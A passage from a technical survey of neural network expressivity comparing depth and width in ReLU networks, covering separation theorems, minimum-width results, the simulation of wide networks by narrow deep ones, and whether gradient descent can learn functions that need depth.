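neurons, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at $d = 100$. A depth-4 network of polynomial width computes the shifted pyramid. The inputs fill the cube $[-1,1]^d$, the target takes values from 0 to 1 and its Lipschitz constant is at most $2\sqrt d$, so nothing about the scale is exponential.

The exponential width is needed to compute the pyramid exactly, but the theorem does not show that the pyramid is hard to approximate. The pyramid is zero except on a fraction of about $1/d!$ of the cube. At $d = 100$ this is roughly $10^{-158}$, so if inputs are uniformly distributed, a network that always outputs zero is correct on almost all of them.

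Krishnan and Mossel proved a tradeoff for exact computation on binary inputs, for networks of all depths. Their function multiplies square roots of primes. For $n$ bits and the first $n$ primes $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$P(x) = \sqrt{\prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i}.$$

With two bits, the possible values are $1, \sqrt2, \sqrt3$ and $\sqrt6$. A network of depth $n+1$ computes $P$ one factor at a time, with two ReLU neurons per factor. This count assumes that later layers can read the input bits directly. A strictly layered network would need up to $n$ more neurons per layer to carry the unread bits forward.

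For the lower bound, they follow the paths through a network from input to output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it if every neuron on the path is active, and contributes nothing otherwise. With binary inputs, every output of the network is therefore a sum of some of these fixed products. A network of depth $k$ and width $w$ has on the order of $w^k$ paths. The $2^n$ values of $P$ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Sums of fewer than $2^n$ fixed numbers cannot produce that many independent values, so

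$$w^k \ge c\,2^n$$

for some constant $c > 0$. At $n = 100$ this is a width of roughly $10^{10}$ at depth 3 and $10^5$ at depth 6, and the bound doesn't restrict the size of the weights. Like the sawtooth, the function separates fixed depth from growing depth, and it gives nothing useful between adjacent depths.

Here the hardness depends entirely on infinite precision. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the first $N$ binary digits of $P(x)$ for any polynomial $N$. Krishnan and Mossel also show why rounding is hard to avoid. A threshold gate with integer weights is the difference of two ReLUs, $\sigma(z+1) - \sigma(z)$, so ReLU networks can simulate threshold circuits with only a constant factor more layers. If a function with outputs 0 and 1 were hard for ReLU networks of every fixed depth, with weights of polynomially many digits, it would also be hard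 for threshold circuits of every fixed depth. Proving such hardness is the same kind of open problem that Vardi and Shamir encountered.

**The maximum.** The most natural target for exact computation is the largest of $d$ numbers. Three ReLU neurons compute the larger of two numbers:

$$\max\{x_1, x_2\} = \sigma(x_1) - \sigma(-x_1) + \sigma(x_2 - x_1).$$

A network that takes maxima in pairs, round by round, computes the maximum of $d$ numbers with depth $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + 1$ and width at most about $1.5d$. It is hard to determine how far the depth can be reduced and how much extra width this requires.

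Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that a network of depth $k$ that computes the maximum exactly on $[0,1]^d$ needs width at least

$$0.1\,d^{\,1 + \frac{1}{2^{k-2}-1}}, \qquad 3 \le k \le \log_2\log_2 d.$$

The exponent is 2 at depth 3, $\tfrac43$ at depth 4 and $\tfrac87$ at depth 5. For $d = 65{,}536$, this gives about 430 million neurons at depth 3 and 264,000 at depth 4, while the tournament has depth 17 and a width of about 98,000. These gaps are only polynomial, but the maximum has Lipschitz constant 1 in every dimension and was not designed to be hard.

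The proof is a counting argument about pairs of input coordinates. Safran first turns the network into one at most twice as wide that computes the maximum on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, with no biases in the first layer and at least two nonzero weights on every first-layer neuron. For each of these neurons, he picks two coordinates with nonzero weights and crosses out that pair. If the original network has width $w$, this crosses out at most $2w$ of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairs.

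If more than $d^2/4$ pairs survive, a classical theorem about graphs guarantees three coordinates whose three pairs all survive. Every first-layer neuron then has a nonzero weight on some coordinate outside the three. Setting the outside coordinates to suitable, extremely negative values keeps each neuron on or off while the three remaining coordinates vary, so the first layer becomes linear. The network then reduces to a depth-2 network that computes the maximum of three numbers, which cannot exist. Hence $d(d-1)/2 - 2w \le d^2/4$, so $w$ is at least about $d^2/8$. At $d = 100$ the theorem requires 1,224 neurons. For greater depths, Safran uses Turán's theorem to find larger sets of coordinates whose pairs all survive and removes one layer at a time.

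Approximating the maximum takes only slightly less width than computing it exactly. Safran and colleagues had shown that networks with width of order $d^2$ at depth 3, or $d^{4/3}$ at depth 5, can approximate it to any accuracy in squared error, with weights that grow as the error shrinks.

Depth 3 may still suffice for every $d$ if the network is wide enough. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no depth-3 network computes the maximum of five numbers. Egor Bakaev and colleagues refuted this with an explicit network. In July 2026 Kilian Rueß and colleagues showed that depth 3 also suffices for ten numbers, which implies that it can compute every continuous piecewise linear function of up to nine variables. The question is open for eleven numbers, and nobody has found a continuous piecewise linear function that depth-3 ReLU networks provably cannot compute when their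 width and weights are unrestricted.

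## Whether extra depth can make up for lost width

The separation theorems show that removing one layer from a network can require exponentially many neurons to compensate. This alone does not make depth more valuable than width. If narrowing a network could require exponentially many layers, neither could efficiently replace the other.

Pu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, raised the converse question of whether extra depth can make up for lost width. In one precise version, the question is whether, for each input dimension $d$, some function can be computed by a ReLU network of fixed depth and width polynomial in $d$, but can be approximated to a fixed accuracy by networks of width at most $10d$ only if their depth is exponential in $d$. If so, width and depth are equally powerful, whereas if a polynomial number of extra layers is always enough,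 depth is more powerful. The 10 could be replaced by another constant, but the limit on the width has to grow with $d$.

### The minimum width

Suppose a network with $d$ inputs has only $d-1$ neurons in its first hidden layer. Then the input can move in some direction without changing any of their weighted sums, so the whole network is constant in that direction, however many layers follow. Pu and colleagues show that if a continuous target on a cube is not constant along any direction, the average error of such networks stays above a fixed positive amount.

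Width $d$ is also too small if the error has to be small everywhere, and the pyramid $\max\{0, 1 - \|x\|_1\}$ is again an example. The simplest case is a network with $d$ neurons in every hidden layer, a continuous, strictly increasing activation and invertible weight matrices. Each hidden layer is then a continuous one-to-one map from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to itself, so together the hidden layers send the inside of the unit ball to the inside of the ball's image. The linear output layer takes its largest value on the surface of that image, so the network's value at the centre of the ball is no larger than its largest value on the unit sphere. The pyramid is 1 at the centre and 0 on the sphere, so the network is off by at least $\tfrac12$ somewhere. The same bound holds for ReLU networks of any depth, because ReLU layers are limits of layers of this kind.

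*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a topological proof that width $d+1$ is necessary for every continuous monotone activation, including the sigmoid and tanh. For ReLU networks with one output, Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke proved in 2017 that $d+1$ is also enough. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) proves the same for several smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as softplus.

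Networks with $m$ outputs are harder to analyse. Hanin and Sellke showed that width $d+m$ is always enough for ReLU networks, and *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space* (Chu and Weinkove, 2026) proved that it is necessary when $d$ is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and $m \le d$. For $d = m = 2$, one function that width 3 cannot approximate is the map that squares a complex number, which wraps the unit circle twice around itself. If a network of width 3 came close to this map, its two outputs would send some closed curve near the circle exactly twice around it. The third neuron's value would have to differ between the two passes at each point of the circle. Together, the three values would then trace a closed curve on a cylinder that winds around twice without crossing itself, which is impossible. Most other combinations of $d$ and $m$ are open.

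The minimum depth, by contrast, does not grow with $d$. Depth 2 is enough for approximation, and *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that depth 3 is enough to compute any ReLU network's function exactly if the width is unlimited. This October result settles the question about the maximum of eleven numbers, which was still open in July.

In threshold networks, extra depth cannot make up for a first layer that is too narrow. As *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) explains, the network's output is constant on each region bounded by the first layer's hyperplanes, however many layers follow. With one input and $m$ neurons in the first layer, there are at most $m+1$ regions, so the network cannot approximate $f(x) = x$ on $[0,1]$ with a maximum error below $1/(2(m+1))$.

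### A lower bound from counting parameters

For ReLU networks, Pu and colleagues proved a polynomial lower bound. For every $k \ge d+4$, some network of depth 3 and width $2k^2$ computes a function that networks of width at most $k^{3/2}$ and depth at most $k+2$ cannot approximate arbitrarily well if their weights stay within a fixed bound.

The proof compares the outputs that the wide and narrow networks can produce at $2k^4$ chosen inputs. The wide networks' possible lists of outputs fill a region of positive volume in $2k^4$ dimensions. The narrow networks have at most about $k^4 + k^3$ parameters, which is too few for their lists to fill any volume in that many dimensions. Almost all of the wide networks' lists are therefore ones that the narrow networks cannot produce.

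At $k = 100$, the wide network has 40,000 hidden neurons and about 400 million weights. The theorem excludes narrow networks with up to 101,000 hidden neurons, but even the largest of these have only about 100 million weights. A narrow network may therefore need more neurons than a wide one, but the theorem doesn't show that it needs more parameters. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the error is.

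Pu and colleagues then tested whether slightly larger narrow networks could imitate wider ones. They drew random depth-3 networks of width 18 to 50 with one or two inputs, and trained networks of width 16 to 34 and depth 5 to 7 to match their outputs. The mean squared error averaged between 0.0003 and 0.008, for outputs that spanned a range of about 10. This is weak evidence about narrowing, because the trained networks were only a little narrower and had roughly twice as many weights. Pu and colleagues wrote that proving a polynomial upper bound seemed "very difficult" and left it as an open problem.

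### Simulating a wide network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, solved the problem by proving the upper bound. Take a ReLU network of width $n \ge d$ and depth $L$, with weights up to $B$, and draw its inputs from a distribution with bounded density on $[-A, A]^d$. For every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a network of width $\max\{5d, 10\}$ and depth

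$$O\big(n^2L^2\log(ABn/\epsilon)\big)$$

that stays within $\epsilon$ of the original on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. The number of parameters is of the same order as the depth, while the original has about $n^2L$. Narrowing therefore multiplies the parameters by at most about $L$ and a logarithm, and the answer to the converse question for ReLU networks is no.

With one hidden layer the simulation is simple. On a bounded region, $d$ neurons in each narrow layer pass the inputs along, after a shift that keeps them positive. One more neuron computes the next neuron of the wide layer, and another keeps a running total, also shifted. A depth-2 network of width $n$ becomes a network of width $d+2$ and depth $n+1$ that computes the same function. With 10 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that means width 12 and depth 1,001. (For inputs in all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, the paper gives a version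 of width $2d+2$. Its printed weights put the running total and the new neuron inside the same ReLU, which can lose part of the total. One extra neuron per layer repairs this.)

For deeper targets the same method needs many more layers because the narrow network can't store a whole layer. It has to recompute the first layer for every neuron in the second, the second for every neuron in the third, and so on, which gives depth $(2n)^{L-1}+2$. At $n = 1{,}000$ and $L = 5$ this is about $10^{13}$ layers.

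Vardi and colleagues avoid the recomputation by packing all outputs of a layer into the digits of a single number. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with outputs 5, 0 and 9, and each output takes four binary digits. The packed number is 0101 0000 1001, or 1289. Let the next layer have two neurons,

$$p = \sigma(2z_1 - 3z_2 - z_3 + 4), \qquad q = \sigma(-z_1 + z_2 + z_3 - 6).$$

The narrow network computes them one after the other:

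1. It reads the digits 0101, recovers $z_1 = 5$ and adds $2 \times 5 = 10$ to a total for positive terms.
2. It reads 0000, recovers $z_2 = 0$ and adds nothing.
3. It reads 1001, recovers $z_3 = 9$ and adds 9 to a total for negative terms.
4. It computes $p = \sigma(10 - 9 + 4) = 5$ and writes 0101 into a new packed number.
5. It returns to 1289, reads all twelve digits again, computes $q = \sigma(-5 + 0 + 9 - 6) = 0$ and appends 0000.

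The new number is 0101 0000, or 80. It contains everything the following layer needs, so the network can discard 1289.

The network can extract the digits with Telgarsky's tent function $f$. Dividing 1289 by $2^{12}$ gives $y \approx 0.3147$. The $i$-th binary digit of $y$ is 0 if the $i$-fold composition $f^i$ is rising at $y$, and 1 if it is falling. Here the first digit is 0 because $y$ is below $\tfrac12$, where $f$ is rising. The second is 1 because $y$ lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$, where $f^2$ is falling. To detect the slope, the network evaluates $f^i$ at two points just to the right of $y$, subtracts, applies a ReLU and rescales the result. Applying $f$ once more gives $f^{i+1}$, whose slope at $y$ determines the next digit.

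Reading each digit takes up to four layers, so the 24 digits in the example take about 96 layers, which replace one layer with six weights. In general, replacing a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs means reading $n^2$ packed values. Each value needs a number of digits proportional to $L\log(ABn/\epsilon)$, because rounding errors can grow by a factor of about $5nB$ in every layer. Multiplying by the $L$ layers gives the depth in the theorem. Vardi and colleagues believe that the extra factor of $L$ could disappear for networks whose layers don't amplify errors this much.

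The exceptional fraction $\delta$ comes from packing the original inputs. Packing rounds real numbers, and rounding has jumps that a ReLU network can only approximate with steep ramps, so the network rounds inputs on the ramps incorrectly. Making $\delta$ smaller increases the weights but adds no neurons. Packing all the coordinates at once takes five neurons per coordinate. Packing them one at a time reduces the width to $\max\{d+2, 10\}$ and multiplies the number of parameters by at most about $d$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

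The dependence on $A$ and $B$ is only logarithmic, so even exponentially large inputs and weights add only a polynomial factor. The theorem therefore applies to Safran's hierarchy. For each fixed $k$, a network of width proportional to $d$ and polynomial depth approximates the target that needs exponential width at depth $k$.

### Width and depth for smooth functions and finite data

The exponential advantage of depth concerns specially built targets. For broad classes of functions, width and depth contribute almost equally. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) shows that networks of width of order $N$ and depth of order $L$ can approximate every Lipschitz function on $[0,1]^d$ with error of order

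$$(N^2L^2\ln N)^{-1/d},$$

for fixed $d$, and that no better rate is possible. Doubling the width reduces the error about as much as doubling the depth, but it quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Neither is an escape from high dimension. At $d = 100$, halving the error requires a product $NL$ about $10^{15}$ times as large.

Depth does better when the target is analytic. In *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, Lai, Sun and Wang (2026) prove that networks of width $N$ and depth $L$ can achieve an error of order $N^{-CL^\tau}$, where the constant $C$ depends on $d$ and on how smooth the target is. They also show that no network can guarantee better than order $N^{-2L}$. The width is in the base and the depth in the exponent, as in Telgarsky's count of linear pieces. But $\tau$ reaches 1 only if the width grows roughly like $L^d$.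 At constant width $\tau$ is $1/(d+2)$, so with ten inputs, doubling the depth increases the exponent by only 6%.

Results on fitting a finite dataset are similar. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) considers networks that must reproduce the labels of any $N$ points in the unit ball whose pairwise distances are at least inverse-polynomial in $N$. Up to logarithms, a width $W$ and depth $L$ satisfying $W^2L^2 \ge N$ are necessary and sufficient. When $W^2L^2 = N$, the number of weights is about $W^2L = N/L$. For a million points, ignoring constants, a network of width 100 and depth 10 has 100,000 weights, while one of width 10 and depth 100 has 10,000.

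A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so those 10,000 weights must hold about 100 binary digits each. The deep network needs fewer weights because it uses more digits for each one. Yang and Yang show that at least about $N$ weights are necessary at any depth if the points may be so close together that $\log(1/\delta)$ is of order $N$, where $\delta$ is now the smallest distance between them.

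*Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) notes that memorising finitely many points does not require a width that grows with the input dimension. Almost any projection onto a line keeps the points distinct, so a single neuron can pass on enough information to tell them apart.

### What counting neurons leaves out

The simulation needs very high numerical precision. Packing 1,000 neuron outputs of eight binary digits each into one number takes 8,000 binary digits, while the common 64-bit format holds 53. The weights are exponential in $nL$. Vardi and colleagues can limit every weight to 2, but the depth then grows to order $n^3L^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the total number of digits in the weights does not seem to fall.

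The narrow replacement also takes longer to run, because parallel hardware can compute all the neurons of a layer at once but has to finish each layer before starting the next. A network with $n = 1{,}000$ and $L = 3$ runs in three steps. Its narrow replacement has on the order of $n^2L^2$, or nine million, layers before counting the logarithmic factor. At a microsecond per layer, each input takes about nine seconds.

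Very deep narrow networks are also hard to train. With random starting weights that are symmetric around zero, and no biases, a ReLU neuron has an even chance of outputting zero on a given input. A layer of ten neurons is entirely off with probability $1/1024$. Later layers then receive only zeros, and no gradient flows back through the dead layer. For a particular input, the signal gets through 100 such layers with probability 91%, but through 10,000 layers with probability 0.006%. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) studies such dead neurons in regression tasks, with networks of width $d$ and $d+1$. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent learns the same function more easily with the wide network or with the narrow one.

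## Whether gradient descent can learn the functions that need depth

In the proofs of the separation theorems, a mathematician who knows the target function chooses every weight of the deep network. Practitioners instead train networks with gradient descent, which starts from random weights, measures the network's average error on examples (the loss), and repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent estimates that direction from a few examples at a time.

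A network can represent a target function if some setting of its weights computes the function exactly, and can approximate it if some setting comes close. It can learn the function if a stated training procedure, started from random weights, reaches such a setting with a reasonable number of examples and steps. The lower bounds for shallow networks hold for every training method, but the existence of a small deep network does not guarantee that training will find it.

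*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of examples needed to learn functions composed of simple pieces with few inputs each. The bound depends on the number of inputs per piece instead of the full input dimension. The paper does not analyse a training procedure, so it leaves open whether gradient descent would find a good network, even with enough data.

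### A Cantor set with no gradient

The property that makes a target function hard for shallow networks may also prevent gradient descent from learning it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, demonstrated this with the Cantor set. Removing the middle third of the interval $[0,1]$, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on, leaves $2^n$ intervals of length $3^{-n}$ after $n$ rounds. The network must label points in these intervals $+1$ and points in the gaps $-1$. A ReLU network of depth $2n+1$ and width 10 can do this by folding the pieces onto each other, while a network with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons exponential in $n$.

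Half the examples are positive and spread evenly over the remaining intervals. If all the negative examples come from the gaps made in the last round, each interval left after round $n-1$ has positive examples in its outer thirds and equally many negative ones in its middle third, and both groups have the same average position.

A ReLU network with random starting weights bends at a limited number of points. The intervals after round $n-1$ fill only a fraction $(2/3)^{n-1}$ of $[0,1]$, so for large $n$ probably no neuron switches on or off inside any of them. On each interval the network's output $N(x)$ is then linear in $x$, and so is its derivative with respect to any weight $w$. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use the hinge loss, $\max\{0, 1 - yN(x)\}$ for label $y$, whose gradient at the start is

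$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial w}(x)\Big].$$

A linear function has the same average over the positive examples in an interval as over the negative ones, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and the gradient is exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights, and the network misclassifies half the examples.

For a network of width 100 and a failure probability of 1%, their theorem applies from $n = 50$, where the efficient network has depth 101. The intervals are then about $10^{-24}$ long, far smaller than the spacing of 64-bit numbers near 1, so that format could not store the examples accurately. The theorem also covers only the starting point of training. Random noise moves stochastic gradient descent away from that point, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the algorithm would wander on a nearly flat loss surface without finding a good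 network.

The starting gradient can be larger if some negative examples come from earlier, wider gaps. For a network of depth $t$ and width $k$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every entry of this gradient is at most 2.5 times the share of negatives that come from roughly the first $\log(4tk^2/\delta)/\log\tfrac32$ rounds. A shallower network can classify these coarse negatives correctly. So, on this family of tasks, gradient descent gets a useful signal only if a shallow network could do better than chance.

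Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 examples built from a two-dimensional Cantor set of five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, wide networks of depth 5 reached almost zero error and did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the negative examples were concentrated in the finest gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient-based training of a deep network fails on any task where shallow networks are exponentially close to chance.

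The same cancellation may keep gradient descent from learning the targets in Safran's 2026 hierarchy. The inputs lie in cubes that are tiny compared with their distance from the origin, so a network with ordinary random weights is linear on almost every cube. Within each cube, the target is a symmetric tent with average $\tfrac12$, so it has the same correlation with any linear function as the constant $\tfrac12$ does. At the start of training, gradient descent on the squared error therefore behaves almost exactly as if the target were that constant.

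### A general theorem about gradients

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, extended the argument to other targets with labels $\pm1$ and inputs uniform on $[0,1]^d$. A network weakly approximates a target if it does better than a trivial predictor by at least an inverse polynomial. They prove that gradient descent on a deep network fails if no depth-3 network, even a very wide one, weakly approximates the target. The proof has four steps:

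1. At the start, the gradient with respect to each weight is, up to sign, the correlation between the target and the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight.
2. Near a standard random start, that derivative is a Lipschitz function of the input, with a moderate constant.
3. A wide enough depth-3 network can approximate any such function. If the target correlated noticeably with the derivative, it would also correlate with a depth-3 network, and that network would weakly approximate it.
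4. If no depth-3 network does so, every entry of the gradient is tiny. The weights barely move, so the same reasoning applies at the next step, and after polynomially many steps the loss has hardly changed.

Telgarsky's sawtooth, with its values turned into $\pm1$ labels, meets the condition. Gradient descent from a standard initialization cannot learn it, even though a deep network can represent it.

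The theorem applies only to training with exact gradients, averaged over the whole input distribution, with or without added random noise. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can carry out any efficient learning algorithm if the network is suitably designed, so ruling out that kind of training would require unproven assumptions like those used in cryptography. The theorem's proof also requires differentiable activations, which excludes the ReLU, although Malach and colleagues expect that it can be adapted.

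The most serious restriction is that the depth-3 network in step 3 has width exponential in $d$. Only targets with exponentially large slopes cannot be approximated by a network that wide, so the theorem fits a setting like Telgarsky's, where $d$ stays fixed and the number of folds grows. It does not cover targets that are hard at depth 2 but easy at depth 3. Malach and colleagues note that the targets of Eldan and Shamir, Safran and Shamir, and Daniely seem to be weakly approximable at depth 2. They leave open whether depth-3 networks can learn those targets to high accuracy.

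A second theorem in the same paper covers statistical query algorithms instead of gradient descent. These algorithms learn only from averages over the data, each correct up to a small error, and almost every standard learning method can work this way. They can weakly learn a class of functions exactly when there is a fixed, polynomially long list of features whose weighted sums weakly approximate every function in the class. No such list exists for the parities of unknown subsets of $n$ bits, because there are $2^n$ parities and any two are uncorrelated on random bits. But small depth-2 ReLU networks with polynomial weights can represent every parity, so a class can be hard for these algorithms to learn without needing depth.

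Malach and colleagues also describe functions that are hard both to approximate at depth 2 and to learn. Each function computes the inner product mod 2 of two strings over an unknown subset of positions. When the subset contains a constant fraction of the positions, a depth-3 network of polynomial size can represent the function, but no depth-2 network of polynomial size weakly approximates it, and no efficient statistical query algorithm learns the class. This doesn't show that the 2024 target of Safran, Reichman and Valiant is unlearnable, because that target uses one fixed inner product, and an algorithm can trivially learn a single function by always returning it.

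### Whether training finds the efficient network

Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested this question on two functions long used to argue for depth. One was parity on 16 to 128 bits. A tree of exclusive-or gates computes the parity of $n$ bits with a number of neurons proportional to $n$. They set the weights of such a tree by hand, added random noise to them, and trained the network on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random strings.

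When training started from the correct weights plus a little noise, it returned to the correct solution. With more noise, including the amount in a typical random start, the error stayed large. Training from ordinary starting values failed even when the connections to use were specified in advance and only those were adjusted.

Part of the difficulty comes from parity itself. The parity of some of the bits is uncorrelated with the parity of all of them, so a network that has built half the tree correctly still does no better than chance, and gradient descent can't lower the loss by building the tree one part at a time.

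The second function was the discrete Fourier transform of $n$ numbers, a linear map that needs $n^2$ weights in a single layer. The fast Fourier transform computes it in several layers with order $n\log n$ weights. Nye and Saxe trained deep linear networks to compute the transform, using exact gradients, which amounts to unlimited data. They also added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Only networks that started near the hand-coded solution reached the $n\log n$ scaling. A deep linear network can also compute the transform with dense weights, so this test shows that learning the right function is easier than finding its efficient form.

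Nye and Saxe suggested that only some compositional functions are learnable, that deep networks succeed for some other reason, or that success depends on special architectures. Later work has mostly explored the first possibility.

### Learning with depth 3 where depth 2 fails

Answering the objection requires a single target with both a lower bound at depth 2 and a training guarantee at depth 3. Safran and Lee (2021) gave the first such result in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*. Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, and Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, later proved others with different targets and training procedures.

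| Result | Target | What training changes | Examples needed | Where depth 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Lee | indicator of a ball | only the output neuron's weights | polynomial, about $d^{36}$ | squared error below order $d^{-4}$ |
| Ren and colleagues | the cone $\max\{0, 1-\lVert x\rVert\}$ | all weights | no count (exact gradients) | error of order $d^{-6}$ |
| Nichani and colleagues | $\max\{0, x^{\top}Ax\}$ | second hidden layer, then output weights | about $d^2$ | error that shrinks as $d$ grows |

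Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent learns the indicator of a ball. Their network has a hidden layer of neurons with fixed random weights and a single output neuron, which takes a weighted sum of their outputs and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Because the random weights have no preferred direction, suitable output weights make the sum depend almost entirely on $\|x\|$. The sum can then exceed 1 inside the ball and fall below 0 outside it, so clipping it gives the indicator. Gradient descent only has to find the weights of the output neuron.

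Their lower bound for squared errors below order $d^{-4}$ applies to every algorithm that returns a depth-2 network. A second lower bound applies to depth-2 networks trained by gradient descent with small enough steps, on inputs that are sums of two random unit vectors. For a fixed squared error $\epsilon$ below $\tfrac1{400}$, this lower bound on training time is polynomial in $d$, with an exponent that grows like $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. It becomes exponential in $d$ only when $\epsilon$ shrinks to about $1/d^2$.

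The explicit constants are far from practical. The theorem requires at least $12000^4$ (about $2 \times 10^{16}$) hidden neurons and more than the cube of that number of examples, which is above $10^{48}$ in every dimension. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce these constants. The exponent 36 in the table is Nichani and colleagues' interpretation of the bound.

In the network of Ren, Zhou and Ge, the first hidden layer passes a single number $F(x)$ to the second. When the first-layer weight vectors point evenly in all directions, $F(x)$ is a multiple of $\|x\|$, so a wide layer computes nearly the right feature even before training. Training must then fit a function of one variable while keeping $F$ close to a multiple of $\|x\|$. The proof splits the loss into one part for each of these two tasks and shows that their gradients barely interfere, so small errors in the first layer don't grow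 exponentially.

The procedure trains both layers together, which is closer to practice than freezing the first. But it uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the exact loss. It also limits the size of each gradient contribution, because the input distribution's heavy tail would otherwise make the gradient undefined. The lower bound requires errors of order $d^{-6}$. The network's one-number bottleneck also builds in the fact that the target depends on a single quantity.

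**The quadratic feature.** Nichani and colleagues use a target that isn't radial in general. It applies a ReLU to a quadratic form $x^\top A x$ with a suitably chosen matrix $A$. The first hidden layer consists of random neurons $\sigma(\langle v, x\rangle)$ that stay fixed, and the weights between the two hidden layers start at zero. After one gradient step on $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with target values $f(x_j)$, every neuron in the second hidden layer receives, up to sign and a scale factor, the input

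$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j)\,K(x_j, x), \qquad K(x', x) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\sigma(\langle v, x'\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle v, x\rangle)\big].$$

This is a smoothed copy of the target, because the kernel $K$ suppresses high frequencies. If the target is a function of $x^\top A x$, the smoothed copy is nearly proportional to $x^\top A x$. The neurons in the second hidden layer then get random biases, and training the output weights on fresh examples fits the one-variable function that maps $x^\top A x$ to the target.

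About $d^2$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the first-layer activation has no constant or linear part. At $d = 100$, $d^2$ is 10,000 and $d^{36}$ is $10^{72}$. The same number of examples is enough if a polynomial of any fixed degree $p$ replaces the ReLU, while the earlier guarantees for depth-2 networks and kernel methods need $d^{\Omega(p)}$ examples. To approximate the ReLU version comparably well, a depth-2 network needs either width or weights that grow faster than any polynomial.

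### Deep quadratic functions

These results separate only depth 2 from depth 3. In July 2026, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* gave the first result of this kind that covers networks of every constant depth. Its inputs are strings of $d$ random bits with values $\pm1$, where $d$ is a power of 2. The product of several such bits is their parity, $-1$ if an odd number of them are $-1$. For $d = 8$, the basic deep quadratic function is

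$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8) + x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big].$$

Each level multiplies pairs of terms from the level below, so a function of $d$ bits has $\log_2 d$ levels and $d-1$ products. The coefficients make the function's mean square 1, with an equal share from each level. The general version shuffles the terms before each pairing, so a learner doesn't know in advance which products to form.

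Different products of bits are uncorrelated, so a polynomial of degree below $\sqrt d$ cannot reproduce any product of $\sqrt d$ or more bits. Those products account for at least half of the target function's mean square, so the polynomial's squared error is at least $\tfrac12$. The lower bound for constant-depth networks follows if every such network within the theorem's conditions is close to a polynomial of this kind.

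To find the polynomial, Ren, Wang and Lee replace each activation function by a polynomial that matches it on an interval around the neuron's average input. Outside these intervals the polynomials can be enormous, and a single bound covering every case where an input leaves its interval doesn't work for more than one hidden layer. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so with intervals of half-width $R$ and $L$ hidden layers, the total degree is at least $R^L$ and the output can reach sizes like $R^{LR^L}$. The chance of leaving an interval is no smaller than about $e^{-R^2}$, which is too large to offset outputs of that size when $L > 1$.

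The proof instead looks at the first layer in which some neuron's input leaves its interval. All inputs to earlier layers are still within their intervals, and the error this can cause depends only on the degree of the layers after it. One can therefore choose the intervals backwards from the output, making each wide enough for the layers that follow. For any constant number of layers, if the weights are bounded by a constant, the final degree is at most a fixed power of $\log d$, which is smaller than $\sqrt d$ for large $d$.

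With every constant set to 1, the bound on the degree is $(\log d)^{12}$ for one hidden layer, which falls below $\sqrt d$ only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{49}$. For two hidden layers the bound is $(\log d)^{60}$, and $d$ must exceed about $10^{348}$.

**Why logarithmic depth succeeds.** The learner trains one layer at a time. Each layer receives the original bits and the products that the previous layer kept, then forms every product of at most two of these. The learner then uses coordinate descent, adjusting one weight at a time to reduce the squared error between the layer's weighted sum and the target, and discards the products whose weights end up near zero.

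For $d = 8$, the first layer has 28 candidate pairs of bits. Only the four pairs in the target correlate with it, each with coefficient 0.29, so training keeps only those four. The second layer multiplies their products together, and training keeps the two products of four bits in the target, each with coefficient 0.41. The third layer multiplies those two to give the product of all eight bits, with coefficient 0.58. Fitting one weight at a time also prevents duplicates, because once one copy of a product has the right weight, a second copy cannot reduce the error further.

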